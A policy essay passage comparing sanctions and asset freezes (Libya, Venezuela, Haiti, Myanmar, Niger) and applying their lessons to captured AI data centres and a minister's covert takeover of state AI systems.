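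Lessors also could not disable the jets remotely, whereas the owners of some stolen farm machines apparently could. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Some went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where tracking devices revealed their location and a remote lock kept them from starting. CNN's unnamed source believed the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock and could in any case sell the machines for parts. A lock on AI chips would face both problems, but it would take effect within hours, whereas the denial of aircraft parts has taken years.

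Russia also had resources that few others who seize hardware could match. It spent 174 billion roubles supporting its airlines in 2022 and had its own aviation regulator, trained mechanics and a large domestic market. A militia with one captured data centre would have none of these and would probably lose capacity faster. A government that seized the data centres on its territory would be closer to Russia's position and could expect to keep at least some of them running for years.

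## Deciding who lawfully controls an asset: Libya and Venezuela

Sanctions on an unlawful holder depend on deciding who the lawful holder is. This was simple for the aircraft in Russia, because the leasing companies could show contracts and serial numbers. Deciding is much harder when two parties claim to speak for the owner, as happened with Libya's oil and with Venezuela's gold and its refineries in the United States. Courts and the UN relied largely on which claimant foreign governments had formally recognised. A captured data centre could raise the same question if it belonged to a state company, or if two governments each claimed the right to license it.

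### Libya's frozen fund

In February and March 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters and rebels, the UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of his family and of several Libyan state institutions, including the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA), which invests the country's oil income. The freeze stopped Gaddafi from spending the money, and the council kept it in place after his death because rival governments and armed groups then competed for control of the state. *Resolution 2819 (2026)* describes the freeze as "protective" and repeats that the assets must eventually go to the Libyan people. The LIA still legally owns its frozen funds, so the council has been able to keep them from all Libyan politicians without deciding which one should control them.

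Frozen funds still have to be managed. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024), the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which reports to the Security Council, found ten countries and 16 financial institutions in repeated breach of the freeze. Some of the breaches had eroded the funds, and banks differed in whether they charged negative interest and management fees. But the panel rejected the Libyan Investment Authority's complaint that the freeze had depleted its assets, finding that they had grown and that the authority had overstated the returns it had missed.

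In January 2025, with Russia abstaining, the UN Security Council allowed the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) to reinvest frozen cash for the first time, the United Nations reported. Cash at one institution may go into low-risk time deposits in the same country. Cash in eight custody accounts linked to bond portfolios may go into bonds and similar instruments. A UN member state must notify the council's Libya sanctions committee, which must approve the reinvestment. Both the principal and the income stay frozen.

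By February 2026 the committee had received only one request to reinvest and had not decided it, according to the panel's next report, *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026). The panel blamed uncertainty among governments and banks about what the new rule meant. Libya Update also mentions a worry that managing the funds might give authority to bodies without recognised legal status.

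In April 2026 the UN Security Council made the rule easier to use. Routine renewals of an approved deposit no longer need a new notice, and the assets can move to another custodian bank in the same country if the council's Libya sanctions committee considers this unavoidable. *Libya* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the council, describes France and the United States pressing for tight safeguards, while China, Bahrain and the African members wanted fewer bottlenecks. The committee then specified in *Implementation Assistance Notice # 8* (2026) which country must give notice, and required yearly reports on each investment. It also interpreted a duty to consult the Libyan government as a duty to inform it, so an official in Tripoli can't hold up a deposit by failing to reply.

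### Ships carrying oil from the wrong seller

The freeze protected wealth that was already abroad, but Libya's oil was still in the ground, often in areas outside the recognised government's control. In early March 2014, rebels holding the eastern port of al-Sidra loaded crude onto a tanker called the Morning Glory, which escaped although Libyan officials had ordered its confiscation. US Navy SEALs boarded it near Cyprus late on 16 March (Associated Press, *SEALs capture former North Korean tanker loaded with stolen Libyan oil*, 2014). The Pentagon said that the cargo belonged to Libya's National Oil Corporation and that the governments of Libya and Cyprus had asked for help (Roulo, *U.S. Personnel Remain Aboard as Seized Tanker Returns to Libya*, 2014). The ship was back in Tripoli a week after the boarding (DW, *Stolen oil tanker returns*, 2014).

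The boarding came three days before the Security Council adopted resolution 2146, so it relied on older law. The tanker had flown a North Korean flag, but North Korea disowned it. Martin Davies, a professor of maritime law, told The World (2014) that the most likely justification was the tanker's lack of nationality, because any country's warship may seize a stateless vessel. A seller using a properly registered tanker could not have been stopped this way.

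The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2146 (2014)* closed that gap with a procedure aimed at individual ships:

1. The Libyan government appoints an official, the focal point, who reports suspect ships to the UN committee. The government also contacts the country where the ship is registered and tries to settle the matter.
2. The committee may list the ship, originally for 90 days at a time.
3. The flag state must order a listed ship not to load, carry or unload the crude. Other states must keep it out of their ports, deny it fuel and forbid payments for the oil.
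4. Warships may inspect a listed ship on the high seas, after seeking the flag state's consent, and direct the oil back to Libya if the Libyan government agrees.

These measures apply to a ship and its cargo, not to the port's workers or the rest of Libya's trade, so they are far narrower than an oil embargo.

The system worked very well in April 2016. A rival government in eastern Libya had set up its own National Oil Corporation, which shipped its first crude on an Indian-flagged tanker, the Distya Ameya (Marine Link's *Eastern Libya Ships First Oil Cargo in Defiance of Tripoli*, 2016). Libya's UN ambassador asked the committee to list the tanker on the Monday it sailed, and the committee agreed that Wednesday (Marine Link's *UN Blacklists India-flagged Ship Carrying Eastern Libya Oil*, 2016). Malta then refused it entry. On India's instructions, the tanker returned and unloaded at a port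 under the recognised oil company's supervision by 6 May, according to Offshore Energy's *UN*, and the committee removed it from the list six days later.

That success remained unusual. In 2017 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya counted one case in which states had successfully implemented the ship sanctions. It reported six more attempts by the eastern company to export crude in 2018, and one alleged attempt in 2022. These counts don't show how many cargoes got through, but if the company had been exporting crude steadily, the panel would very likely have recorded more attempts.

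Diesel was harder to control than crude. Crude has to be refined, and refiners usually want to know where their oil came from, but diesel is ready to use. Smugglers mostly sold it as ship's fuel, transferring it between vessels at sea. The panel identified 185 illicit diesel exports from Benghazi's old harbour between March 2022 and October 2024, totalling about 1.1 million tonnes. Its 2026 report found that at least 50 tankers had carried refined products out of Libya since November 2024. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites an estimate by The Sentry, an investigative group, that fuel smuggling cost the Libyan state $20 billion from 2022 to 2024.

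The procedure also depended on one vulnerable official, the focal point. The panel called the focal-point mechanism inoperable because armed groups pressured any official who threatened their interests. The panel had kept its own contact with the focal point to a minimum for fear of reprisals. Libya confirmed a new focal point in January 2026. In July the committee listed a ship called the Avax for a year, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds One Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026).

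A deeper weakness of Resolution 2146 was its assumption that the recognised government would object to unlawful sales. That government approved the contract of Arkenu, a private Libyan oil company. The panel found that Arkenu was controlled by Saddam Haftar, a son of the commander who controls eastern Libya, and had moved more than $3 billion of oil revenue abroad between January 2024 and November 2025. According to the panel, Haftar had agreed the arrangement with Ibrahim Dabiba, the nephew of the prime minister in Tripoli. Middle East Forum's *U.N. Accusations About 'Oil Smuggling' in Libya Miss the Mark* defends the company, arguing that it obeys Libyan law and works with the oil ministry and the National Oil Corporation. Even if the contract was formally valid, that defence is hard to reconcile with the panel's evidence that Arkenu paid no taxes and exceeded its export limits. But because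 the government had approved the contract, a focal point in Tripoli would have had no ship to report.

Under the council's resolution of April 2026, a person can now face sanctions for supporting armed groups through payments for Libyan crude that go anywhere except the National Oil Corporation's account at the Libyan Foreign Bank. Foreign banks can apply this rule by checking an account number, which is much easier than judging a Libyan oil contract.

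### Venezuela's gold in London

In January 2019 two men claimed to be president of Venezuela. Nicolás Maduro had begun a second term after an election that the opposition and many foreign governments rejected. Juan Guaidó, who led the opposition-controlled National Assembly, argued that the presidency was vacant and that the constitution made him interim president. The United States recognised Guaidó on 23 January and Britain followed on 4 February, but Maduro kept control of the army, the ministries and the territory.

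The Bank of England was holding about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank, worth nearly $2 billion in 2020. The central bank's board appointed by Maduro asked for the gold, saying it would pay for pandemic relief through the UN. A rival board appointed by Guaidó told the Bank of England to keep it. The Bank of England couldn't safely obey either board, because if it gave the gold to the wrong one, it might still owe the same amount to the right one.

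The UK Supreme Court ruled on 20 December 2021. Lord Lloyd-Jones started from the "one voice" principle, under which British judges accept the government's statement about whom it recognises as a foreign head of state. The Court of Appeal had thought that Britain might still recognise Maduro as president in practice, because it had maintained diplomatic relations with his government. Lloyd-Jones disagreed because the foreign secretary had clearly recognised Guaidó as president, which ruled out recognising Maduro as well.

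That did not prove that Guaidó had validly appointed his board. Venezuela's highest court, which Maduro's allies dominated, had declared the appointments void. Lloyd-Jones held that English judges should not question a foreign state's executive acts within its own territory, and this protected the appointments. But the same protection does not cover foreign court judgments, which English judges accept or reject under ordinary rules on matters such as fair procedure and British public policy. The Supreme Court therefore sent the case back, and in July 2022 the High Court refused to recognise the Venezuelan rulings. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in June 2023.

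By then the opposition's own assembly had voted, in December 2022, to end Guaidó's interim government. Britain had stopped recognising him but still rejected Maduro's legitimacy. Maduro's board could not collect the gold, and its opponents no longer had a president to act for. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. That did not automatically release the gold, because Britain had yet to decide whether to recognise her.

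The one-voice principle gave the Bank a clear rule, but it made the ownership of billions of dollars depend on a foreign-policy statement. It also could not settle ownership once ministers stopped recognising anyone. The resulting uncertainty did little harm because the asset was gold, which keeps indefinitely in a vault and has risen steeply in price since 2019.

### Citgo and its creditors

A business needs someone to run it while control of it is disputed. Citgo runs three large refineries in the United States and belongs, through holding companies, to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. The US Treasury blocked PDVSA on 28 January 2019 but licensed Citgo to keep operating. Guaidó appointed a new PDVSA board, which replaced Citgo's directors. The ousted directors sued in Delaware and lost, because the judge held that US recognition of Guaidó bound the courts and that she could not review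 whether his appointments were valid under Venezuelan law.

At first, the Treasury also let American refiners keep buying PDVSA's crude if they paid into blocked accounts that Maduro could not use. PDVSA had little reason to make sales that earned it nothing, and it soon demanded payment in advance and sent its oil elsewhere, mostly to Asia.

Recognition kept Maduro from controlling Citgo, but its lawful owner could still lose it to Venezuela's creditors. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had won more than $1 billion in arbitration after Venezuela took over its gold project. In 2019 an American appeals court let it pursue the shares in Citgo's parent company, ruling that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so closely that the two were effectively one debtor. Other creditors joined, with claims totalling roughly $20 billion. In November 2025 a federal judge in Delaware approved a sale for about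 $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. Venezuela's representatives appealed, and the buyer still needed a Treasury licence.

### Preserving a captured data centre

Suppose a faction captures a data centre that belongs to a national cloud company and keeps selling its computing time to foreign customers. The data centre is more like a Libyan oil port than like Venezuela's gold or Citgo, because the faction holds the machines while much of the company's money and many of its suppliers and customers are abroad. Venezuela's gold was in London and Citgo was in the United States, so the governments that imposed the freeze could enforce it.

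Outside governments should freeze the company's property wherever they can reach it, without taking ownership of it. The United States did this with Myanmar's reserves after the coup there. Confiscating the property would punish the victim and make the government that took it one more claimant. The freeze should also hold off creditors for a fixed period, because Citgo's lawful representatives spent years fighting over the company in court.

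A licence for upkeep should be in place from the first day. It should cover insurance, fire protection, basic cooling and the wages of the owner's engineers, but exclude new processors and anything else that makes the site more powerful. Some of this work will also help the faction, but governments can limit that by approving one job at a time and paying suppliers directly.

The Security Council took 14 years to let the Libyan Investment Authority reinvest its frozen cash. Chips, unlike gold, lose most of their value within a few years, so a licence for a cloud company should allow someone to immediately sell or rent out any equipment beyond the faction's reach. The proceeds should stay frozen for the owner.

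A ban on what the site produces is harder to enforce than it was for crude, because there is no ship to inspect and no way to return computing time once a customer has used it. The payment rule is easier to copy. Governments would publish the site's network addresses and the names it trades under, and require anyone who buys its computing time to pay into a single account belonging to the lawful company. Anyone who paid elsewhere could be sanctioned. Judging by PDVSA's response in 2019, the faction would stop serving customers whose money it could not get. Those customers should have perhaps two weeks to retrieve their data before the rule takes effect.

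Some buyers would keep buying computing time despite the ban, because it can be sold in small amounts to people who can hide their identities. In this respect it is more like smuggled diesel than a tanker of crude. The faction would probably lose its large, reputable customers and be left with a smaller trade, paid for in cryptocurrency at lower prices.

Somebody also has to act for the company. If its ownership is clear, its existing board should do this, from abroad if necessary. If two boards compete, a court can appoint a neutral receiver for limited tasks. The High Court in London did this in 2015, when two rival chairmen claimed to run the LIA, so that the fund could continue its lawsuits against Goldman Sachs and Société Générale. The fund lost against Goldman, but Société Générale paid €963 million to settle in 2017.

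A trustee needs to be out of the seizer's reach, and Libya's focal point was not. It also helps if the trustee has no stake in the outcome. In January 2026 President Trump ordered that Venezuelan oil revenue in US Treasury accounts remain Venezuela's property, held in American custody and protected from creditors. The order protected the money quickly, but the custodian was the government that had just removed Venezuela's president and wanted to influence how his successors spent it.

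The terms for returning an asset should be set in advance. Libya's assets are due back "at a later stage", with no date or test specified, and Britain set no terms for returning Venezuela's gold. For a data centre, the trustee could hand back control once engineers had inspected the machines and it had received either a joint instruction from both claimants or a final ruling from a named arbitration tribunal. If it received neither within two years, the trustee would sell whatever equipment it could reach, while the equipment still had value, and hold the cash.

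### When the lawful owner is in doubt

If the country has two governments, each may appoint its own board for the cloud company. Outsiders should first freeze the assets, which they can do without choosing between the boards. They have to choose only when somebody asks for the money or the encryption keys. Accepting the recognised government's board at that point gives banks and courts a clear answer, but giving that board everything at once is unsafe. Guaidó lost his position within four years, and in Libya the panel found that people close to the recognised government were sharing oil revenue with its rival. The trustee should release money only for specific purposes, such as wages, and publish what it has paid.

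Now suppose there is one government, and its minister of communications ignores an order from its own courts to return the data centre to the company. Nobody disputes who governs, so recognition does not help, but the reasoning in the gold case does. An English court would be reluctant to question the minister's decision about property in his own country, but it could accept a local judgment that the decision was unlawful, provided that the local court was independent and had heard both sides. Foreign governments could use the same test. A fair judgment would give them much better grounds for sanctions on the minister than their own reading of local law, and they could lift the sanctions when he obeyed it. A judgment from a court that the ruler controls should count for very little, whichever side it favours.

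The hardest case is when powerful states recognise different claimants. The United States, Britain and dozens of other countries recognised Guaidó, while China and Russia continued to deal with Maduro. A data centre in such a dispute might lose its American cloud contracts and bank accounts but still buy equipment lawfully from a Chinese supplier. Governments that disagree about the owner may still agree that neither side should sell the asset. The Security Council adopted the April 2026 resolution on Libya unanimously, although Russia, China and the African members had resisted a British proposal to let states enforce the oil measures through regional organisations. A common freeze is therefore easier to agree on than common enforcement. If governments could not agree even on a freeze, the United States could still use its export controls on advanced chips, which apply abroad whichever claimant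 the buyer's government recognises.

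## Sanctions on coup governments: Haiti, Myanmar and Niger

After a coup, foreign governments usually know who the lawful government was, because soldiers have just removed it in public, but they lack a way to make the new rulers leave. They tried a trade embargo against Haiti's officers in the early 1990s, sanctions on selected people and companies in Myanmar from 2021, and border closures and a freeze on funds against Niger in 2023. Only Haiti's officers gave up power, and they agreed to go while American paratroopers were on their way to remove them.

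### The African Union's rule and a takeover through AI

Most governments decide case by case whether to punish a coup, but the African Union (AU) has a standing rule. Its predecessor agreed in 2000 on four unacceptable ways of taking or keeping power, and the African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007, added a fifth. In the text published by the African Court, unconstitutional changes of government include:

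- a coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace one;
- its replacement by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election;
- a change to the constitution or the law that infringes the principles of democratic change of government.

The AU's Peace and Security Council must suspend a country from the union's activities once it observes such a change there and diplomacy has failed. The text reproduced by NTJWG, a Zimbabwean transitional-justice group, also bars the perpetrators from the elections held to restore democracy and from positions of responsibility in their state's political institutions. An AU court may try them, and the union must penalise any member state that instigated or supported the takeover. The council lifts the sanctions once the situation that led to the suspension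 "is resolved", which the text does not define.

These penalties apply automatically only after the council has made its finding, and the council can avoid making one. In November 2017, Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his house until he resigned, and his party replaced him through constitutional procedures. The AU welcomed the resignation and never suspended Zimbabwe. It suspended Gabon after a coup in 2023 but readmitted it in 2025, after the coup leader won a presidential election that the charter should have barred him from contesting.

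Suppose a security minister secretly makes the AI systems that direct a country's police and civil service obey him alone. Parliament still sits, the courts stay open, and the president signs whatever the systems draft. The minister has not used rebels or mercenaries or lost an election, and he may not need to change any law. His takeover could still be a coup, because the charter does not require a coup to involve soldiers. The charter's list is also open-ended and covers illegal ways of keeping power as well as gaining it. The rule could therefore apply, but the council would have to discover what the minister had done and decide that it was illegal, even if the law gave him authority over those systems. Judging by its response to Zimbabwe, the council would probably accept the appearance of constitutional government.

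*Presidential term limits and the African Union* discusses a similar problem, presidents who amend the constitution to stay in office, and argues that the AU should monitor such amendments more actively. In a takeover through AI, monitors would need to find out whether ministers and judges can still override the systems that carry out their orders. Records of who holds administrator access would be better evidence of this than the text of the constitution.

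### Haiti: from a leaky embargo to a near-total one

On 30 September 1991 Haiti's army, under General Raoul Cédras, overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the country's first freely elected president. The Organization of American States (OAS) called for an embargo within days, but it could only recommend one to its members, and European countries outside the OAS kept selling Haiti oil. The UN Security Council did not make any of the restrictions binding worldwide until almost 21 months after the coup.

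| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1991 | The OAS asks its members to stop trading with Haiti and freeze its government's assets |
| February 1992 | The United States partly lifts its embargo so that assembly factories can resume exports |
| June 1993 | The Security Council bans sales of oil and arms to Haiti and freezes government funds |
| August 1993 | The council suspends these measures after Cédras agrees to step down |
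| October 1993 | The council reimposes them when he does not |
| May 1994 | The council bans nearly all trade except in food and medicine, and bars officers and their families from travelling |
| July 1994 | The council authorises member states to use force |

Ten days after the UN oil embargo took effect, Cédras signed an agreement to step down by 15 October 1993, with Aristide to return two weeks later. The Security Council suspended the sanctions in August, before Cédras had stepped down or Aristide had returned. On 11 October, an armed crowd in Port-au-Prince stopped an American ship carrying military trainers from docking, and it left the next day. The Council reimposed the embargo that month, but the army and its suppliers had had about seven weeks to restock fuel.

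Much of the fuel that reached Haiti under the embargo came over the border from the Dominican Republic. Army officers controlled or taxed this trade, and the police chief, Michel François, was among those who profited. Each tightening of the embargo raised the price of smuggled petrol, which made an officer's permission to bring it in more valuable. The Security Council did not urge all countries to freeze the officers' own money until May 1994, more than two and a half years after the coup.

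Ordinary Haitians suffered far more. A systematic review, *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security*, reports that the price of basic foods rose fivefold between 1991 and 1993. The share of babies with a low birth weight rose from an estimated 10 percent to 15 percent, and acute malnutrition among children under five rose from 3.4 percent in 1990 to 7.8 percent. Mango exports, on which many poor people depended, declined. Another review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, also reports job losses in factories that made clothing and sports goods. Exempting food did not protect people who had lost the income to buy it. The fivefold price rise came before the near-total embargo of May 1994, so even a leaky embargo may have done serious harm.

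These figures compare Haiti before and after the coup, so they don't isolate the effect of sanctions. The army's violence drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, and foreign donors suspended aid. The nutrition review also describes aid agencies bypassing the state to avoid legitimizing the regime, while many good government employees left and never came back. Some of the damage would have happened without the embargo. But the loss of export jobs is hard to blame on anything else, and the review links part of the malnutrition to mothers who had to leave home to earn money.

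The officers gave in quickly once the threat of force was credible. On 18 September 1994, the former American president Jimmy Carter and two colleagues were in Port-au-Prince negotiating the officers' departure when aircraft carrying the invasion force took off from the United States. Cédras agreed to go that day. American troops landed unopposed the next morning, Cédras left for Panama in October, and Aristide returned. As an inducement to leave, the United States released the officers' frozen money and rented Cédras's houses.

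The threat of invasion was decisive. Cédras had survived almost three years of sanctions, including four months of the near-total embargo, but he gave way within hours of the aircraft leaving. The offer of a comfortable exile made it easier for him to give way. The embargo may have weakened the officers by then, and it had certainly shown the Security Council that milder measures were not working.

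### Myanmar: stopping the money first

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021. Three days later, someone acting in the name of the country's central bank tried to move about $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that the New York Fed's safeguards stopped the transfer and that officials then delayed approving it until President Biden signed an order letting them block it indefinitely. The junta also installed a new central bank governor and detained key economic officials, according to the South China Morning Post's *Myanmar coup*.

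The first obstacle was therefore an internal check at a bank. Cho, in *US Blocks Myanmar Military's Attempt to Withdraw $1 Billion*, notes that the check worked automatically, before the United States had announced any sanctions. If the bank had obeyed a correctly formatted request, the money would have been gone six days before the United States issued its order.

That order, number 14014, *Blocking Property With Respect to the Situation in Burma* (2021), lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners who have undermined democratic institutions or arbitrarily detained people in Myanmar. The Treasury can also freeze people's property for their position or family ties alone. This covers military leaders, government officials, and the spouses and adult children of anyone already blocked. The order counts the central bank as part of the government. It requires no advance warning, because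 a warned target could move funds instantly. A president could use the same ground, undermining democratic institutions, in an order against a foreign official who took over a state through its AI systems.

The United States targeted the army's sources of money and equipment. The order does not generally ban trade or banking with Myanmar, according to guidance quoted by WorldECR (2024). In March 2021 BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) restricted exports to the ministries of defence and home affairs and to two military conglomerates. BIS also adopted a presumption of refusing licences for goods meant for military use. The South China Morning Post reported that the listings would probably have little impact because the four were not major importers. It quoted William Reinsch, the former American export-control official, who thought that targeting the coup leaders' financial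 assets would do more. Export controls would hurt a junta more if it had seized a data centre, since it could hardly make advanced chips at home.

Later that month the Treasury froze the conglomerates' property. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Military Holding Companies in Burma* (2021) describes their interests in banking, mining, beer, tobacco and telecommunications. One had 1,793 institutional shareholders, including regional commands, battalions and platoons, which drew extra income from its profits with no public accounting. In the same announcement, the Treasury provided general licences for aid groups and for companies that needed time to end their dealings. The announcement also records that Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, had been under American sanctions since December 2019 for human rights abuses. Those personal sanctions had been in place for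 fourteen months when he seized power and had not deterred him.

#### Gas and jet fuel

The state oil and gas company, Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise (MOGE), was the regime's largest single source of foreign revenue. The EU sanctioned MOGE in February 2022. In October 2023, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Financial Services with Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise* announced a narrower measure that barred Americans from providing MOGE with financial services from 15 December. OFAC's *Directive 1 Under Executive Order 14014* classed MOGE as an arm of the government, which would have justified freezing all its property, but OFAC did not do so.

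A ban on American banking services mainly affects payments in dollars. The Irrawaddy reported in 2024 that at least $55 million a month of MOGE's revenue was reaching the state-owned Myanma Economic Bank in Thai baht. Tom Andrews, then the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, asked governments to act together to cut the bank off from international finance, because sanctions by one country would leave it other routes.

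Jet fuel seemed a better target, because the army had aircraft and most of its opponents did not. In August 2023 the U.S. Department of the Treasury made any foreigner working in Myanmar's jet-fuel sector liable to sanctions (*Treasury Expands Burma-Related Sanctions and Designates Additional Jet Fuel Suppliers in Burma*, 2023). OFAC (2023) said it was interested in military users and would not pursue sales to commercial airlines. That protects passengers, but a seller cannot always tell which aircraft will use its fuel.

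Suppliers began to hide the jet fuel trade. Amnesty International found that at least three shipments reached Myanmar between January and June 2024 after several resales, according to Airforce Technology's *Opaque jet fuel imports under scrutiny amid Myanmar airstrike concerns*. Iran then became the main supplier. In *Iranian deliveries fuel Myanmar junta’s expanding air campaign against civilians*, Finch and Ghoshal (2026) traced about 175,000 tons in nine shipments between October 2024 and December 2025. They cite monitors who counted at least 1,728 civilians killed in government airstrikes since those deliveries began.

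Myanmar's foreign exchange regulator helped disguise purchases of Iranian jet fuel. Reuters' *How purchases of sanctioned Iranian jet fuel were disguised by Myanmar* quotes a November 2025 letter in which the regulator promised import papers describing a cargo as diesel "instead of jet fuel". The sales contract listed the origin as South Africa, which had sold Myanmar no diesel that year. The buyer agreed to pay $15.8 million for about 113,000 barrels, or roughly $140 a barrel. The price in an earlier contract was about $129 a barrel, more than 50 percent above a global benchmark for diesel.

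The buyers were probably paying for secrecy as well as fuel, which supports Reuters' view that the sanctions had some effect. But the junta could afford the shipments. At about 7.9 barrels to the ton and $130 a barrel, all nine would have cost around $180 million, little more than three months of the gas revenue that Andrews found reaching the state bank. The army has also been reducing its need for imported fuel. According to Burma Campaign UK's *EU Must Close Sanctions Loophole* (2026), it was starting up its own jet-fuel refinery in October 2026, and EU rules still let European companies work on the country's oil and gas fields.

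#### What the banks changed

The clearest effects came from banks in neighbouring countries. Andrews found that the Myanmar army's purchases of weapons and supplies through the international banking system fell by a third, from $377 million in the 2022 financial year to $253 million in 2023, according to The Star's *Myanmar military favouring Thai banks over Singapore banks for arms transactions* (2024). After Singapore's government investigated the trade in response to an earlier report, sales by companies there fell from more than $110 million to just over $10 million, and the number of companies involved fell from 81 to six.

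Thai suppliers doubled their sales to over $120 million, replacing roughly three-fifths of what Singapore's companies had lost. But The Diplomat's *Thailand Is the Myanmar Military's Gateway to the Global Financial System* (2024) reports that after the United States sanctioned the Myanma Foreign Trade Bank, Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, stopped dealing with it. Military purchases through Kasikornbank fell from $35 million to $5 million in a year. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Junta Evading International Sanctions* (2024) explains that the regime meanwhile moved most of its foreign revenue from the sanctioned bank to the Myanma Economic Bank, an unsanctioned bank it also controlled.

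Lower demand probably didn't cause the fall in purchases, since the civil war was growing. But the figures leave out anything the army bought outside the formal banking system or made in Myanmar. So the banks and the sanctions made buying harder, but they cut purchases by less than a third if some purchases only moved outside the recorded figures. UN News' *Rights expert urges banks to stop financing Myanmar junta weapons trade* reports that Andrews attributed the gaps to governments failing to coordinate their measures and the junta changing banks.

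#### Lifting without the stated conditions

In 2023 the Treasury said that people could leave the sanctions list if they took real steps to restore democracy and separated themselves from the regime. Its later removals do not clearly meet that standard. In July 2025 it delisted several allies of the generals, including Sit Taing Aung and his company Suntac Technologies, which it had accused of supplying the army. Reuters' *US lifts some Myanmar sanctions, says no link to general's letter* notes that the removals came two weeks after Min Aung Hlaing praised President Trump in a letter and asked him to ease sanctions. Officials denied a connection, and the Treasury declined to explain its decision.

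Another delisting, that of Theint Win Htet in October 2026, had a better justification. She is the daughter of a businessman accused of importing fuel for the army. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, she told an American court that she had no active role in his business, that her credit cards had stopped working and that she could not finish her studies in the United States. The provision on adult children makes it harder to hide money with relatives, but it can also punish someone who has done nothing. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *US holds more secret talks with Myanmar's military-backed rulers in Tokyo* (2026), the State Department described the decision as part of a new approach to Myanmar. It did not say that her listing had been a mistake.

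Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026 after pro-military parties won elections, according to Anews' *Myanmar commutes all death sentences in first such move* (2026). He remains under American sanctions. The national emergency behind the 2021 order continues, although President Trump said in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) that he was ready to "calibrate pressure". American officials met Min Aung Hlaing in September and his government's representatives in October. Reuters' *US opens direct talks with Myanmar, reversing years of isolation* describes the main American interests as the release of a detained businessman, action against online scam centres, and possibly access to rare earths.

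European governments have changed their sanctions less. The EU renewed its sanctions in April for another year, covering 105 people and 22 organisations, but kept Myanmar's trade preferences to protect garment workers, most of them young women, according to UA.News' *US begins talks with Myanmar’s military authorities*. Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI updates its Myanmar and Global Human Rights and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Britain added four people to its Myanmar list on 23 November. The generals now have a serious prospect of relief from US sanctions, although they have not restored the government they removed.

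### Niger: closed borders and a power cut

Soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that then had 15 members, imposed sanctions jointly with Niger's currency union. ECOWAS demanded Bazoum's return to office within a week and threatened to use force.

The sanctions on Niger were among the fastest and broadest imposed in response to a coup. ECDPM's *Niger’s coup* explains that member states suspended all commercial and financial dealings with Niger and froze the government's assets at the regional central bank and state companies' accounts at commercial banks. According to PBS's *Many in Niger are suffering under coup-related sanctions*, neighbours closed their borders and Nigeria cut off its electricity supply to Niger, which had provided more than 70 percent of the country's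 power.

Food prices in Niger rose within days of the sanctions, partly because people were stocking up. A shopper at one market in the capital told Reuters that a sack of rice had gone up by more than a third (*Food prices soar after sanctions on coup-hit Niger*, 2023). By September, FEWS NET (2023), which monitors famine risk, reported a significant decline in supplies and sharp price rises, especially for imported food. Al-Quds reported that medicines also ran short, since most came through the port of Cotonou in Benin, and power cuts slowed local factories. The World Bank warned that the crisis could leave another 7 million people severely food insecure, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

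The national figures are less dramatic than the market reports, but still bad for one of the world's poorest countries. The World Bank's *2024 Economic Update Niger* (2024) cut its growth estimate for 2023 from 6.9 percent to 2.0 percent. Another World Bank analysis found that inflation averaged 1.2 percent in the first half of that year and 6.3 percent in the second. It also reports that the government kept paying public-sector salaries, cut investment instead, and increased local power generation. Niger also defaulted on its regional debts. These choices spread the cost among the public and foreign lenders while protecting the soldiers and civil servants on whom the junta relied.

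Other shocks hit Niger around the same time as the sanctions. Most donors paused their aid immediately after the coup, according to the World Bank and World Food Programme's *Socio economic impacts of the Political Crisis, ECOWAS and WAEMU Sanctions* (2023), which treats the aid pause and the sanctions together. Six days before the coup, India, the world's largest rice exporter, had banned exports of non-basmati white rice, which made up about a quarter of its rice exports. The power cut and the shortage of goods from Benin clearly resulted from the sanctions, but nobody can say exactly how much of the inflation or lost growth the sanctions caused.

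#### The lifting and the departures

Outside pressure gave the junta someone to blame. Its leader, Abdourahamane Tiani, told Nigeriens to expect difficult times and called for unity, and supporters interviewed by PBS called the suffering a worthy sacrifice. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso kept trading with Niger. Obasi (2023), of the International Crisis Group, observed in December that Bazoum was no closer to returning to power and that civilians in Niger and northern Nigeria were bearing much of the hardship. He urged ECOWAS to target the junta leaders' own interests instead.

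ECOWAS never used the force it had threatened. On 28 January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving the bloc, and on 24 February ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions, citing humanitarian reasons. Bazoum was still in detention. The three departures took effect in January 2025.

The sanctions and the threat of invasion probably hastened the break with ECOWAS, although the three governments had already formed their own defence alliance in September 2023 and were turning from France to Russia. ECOWAS now has less leverage over them, because it can no longer suspend Niger and a future threat to close the borders would carry less weight with governments that have already left.

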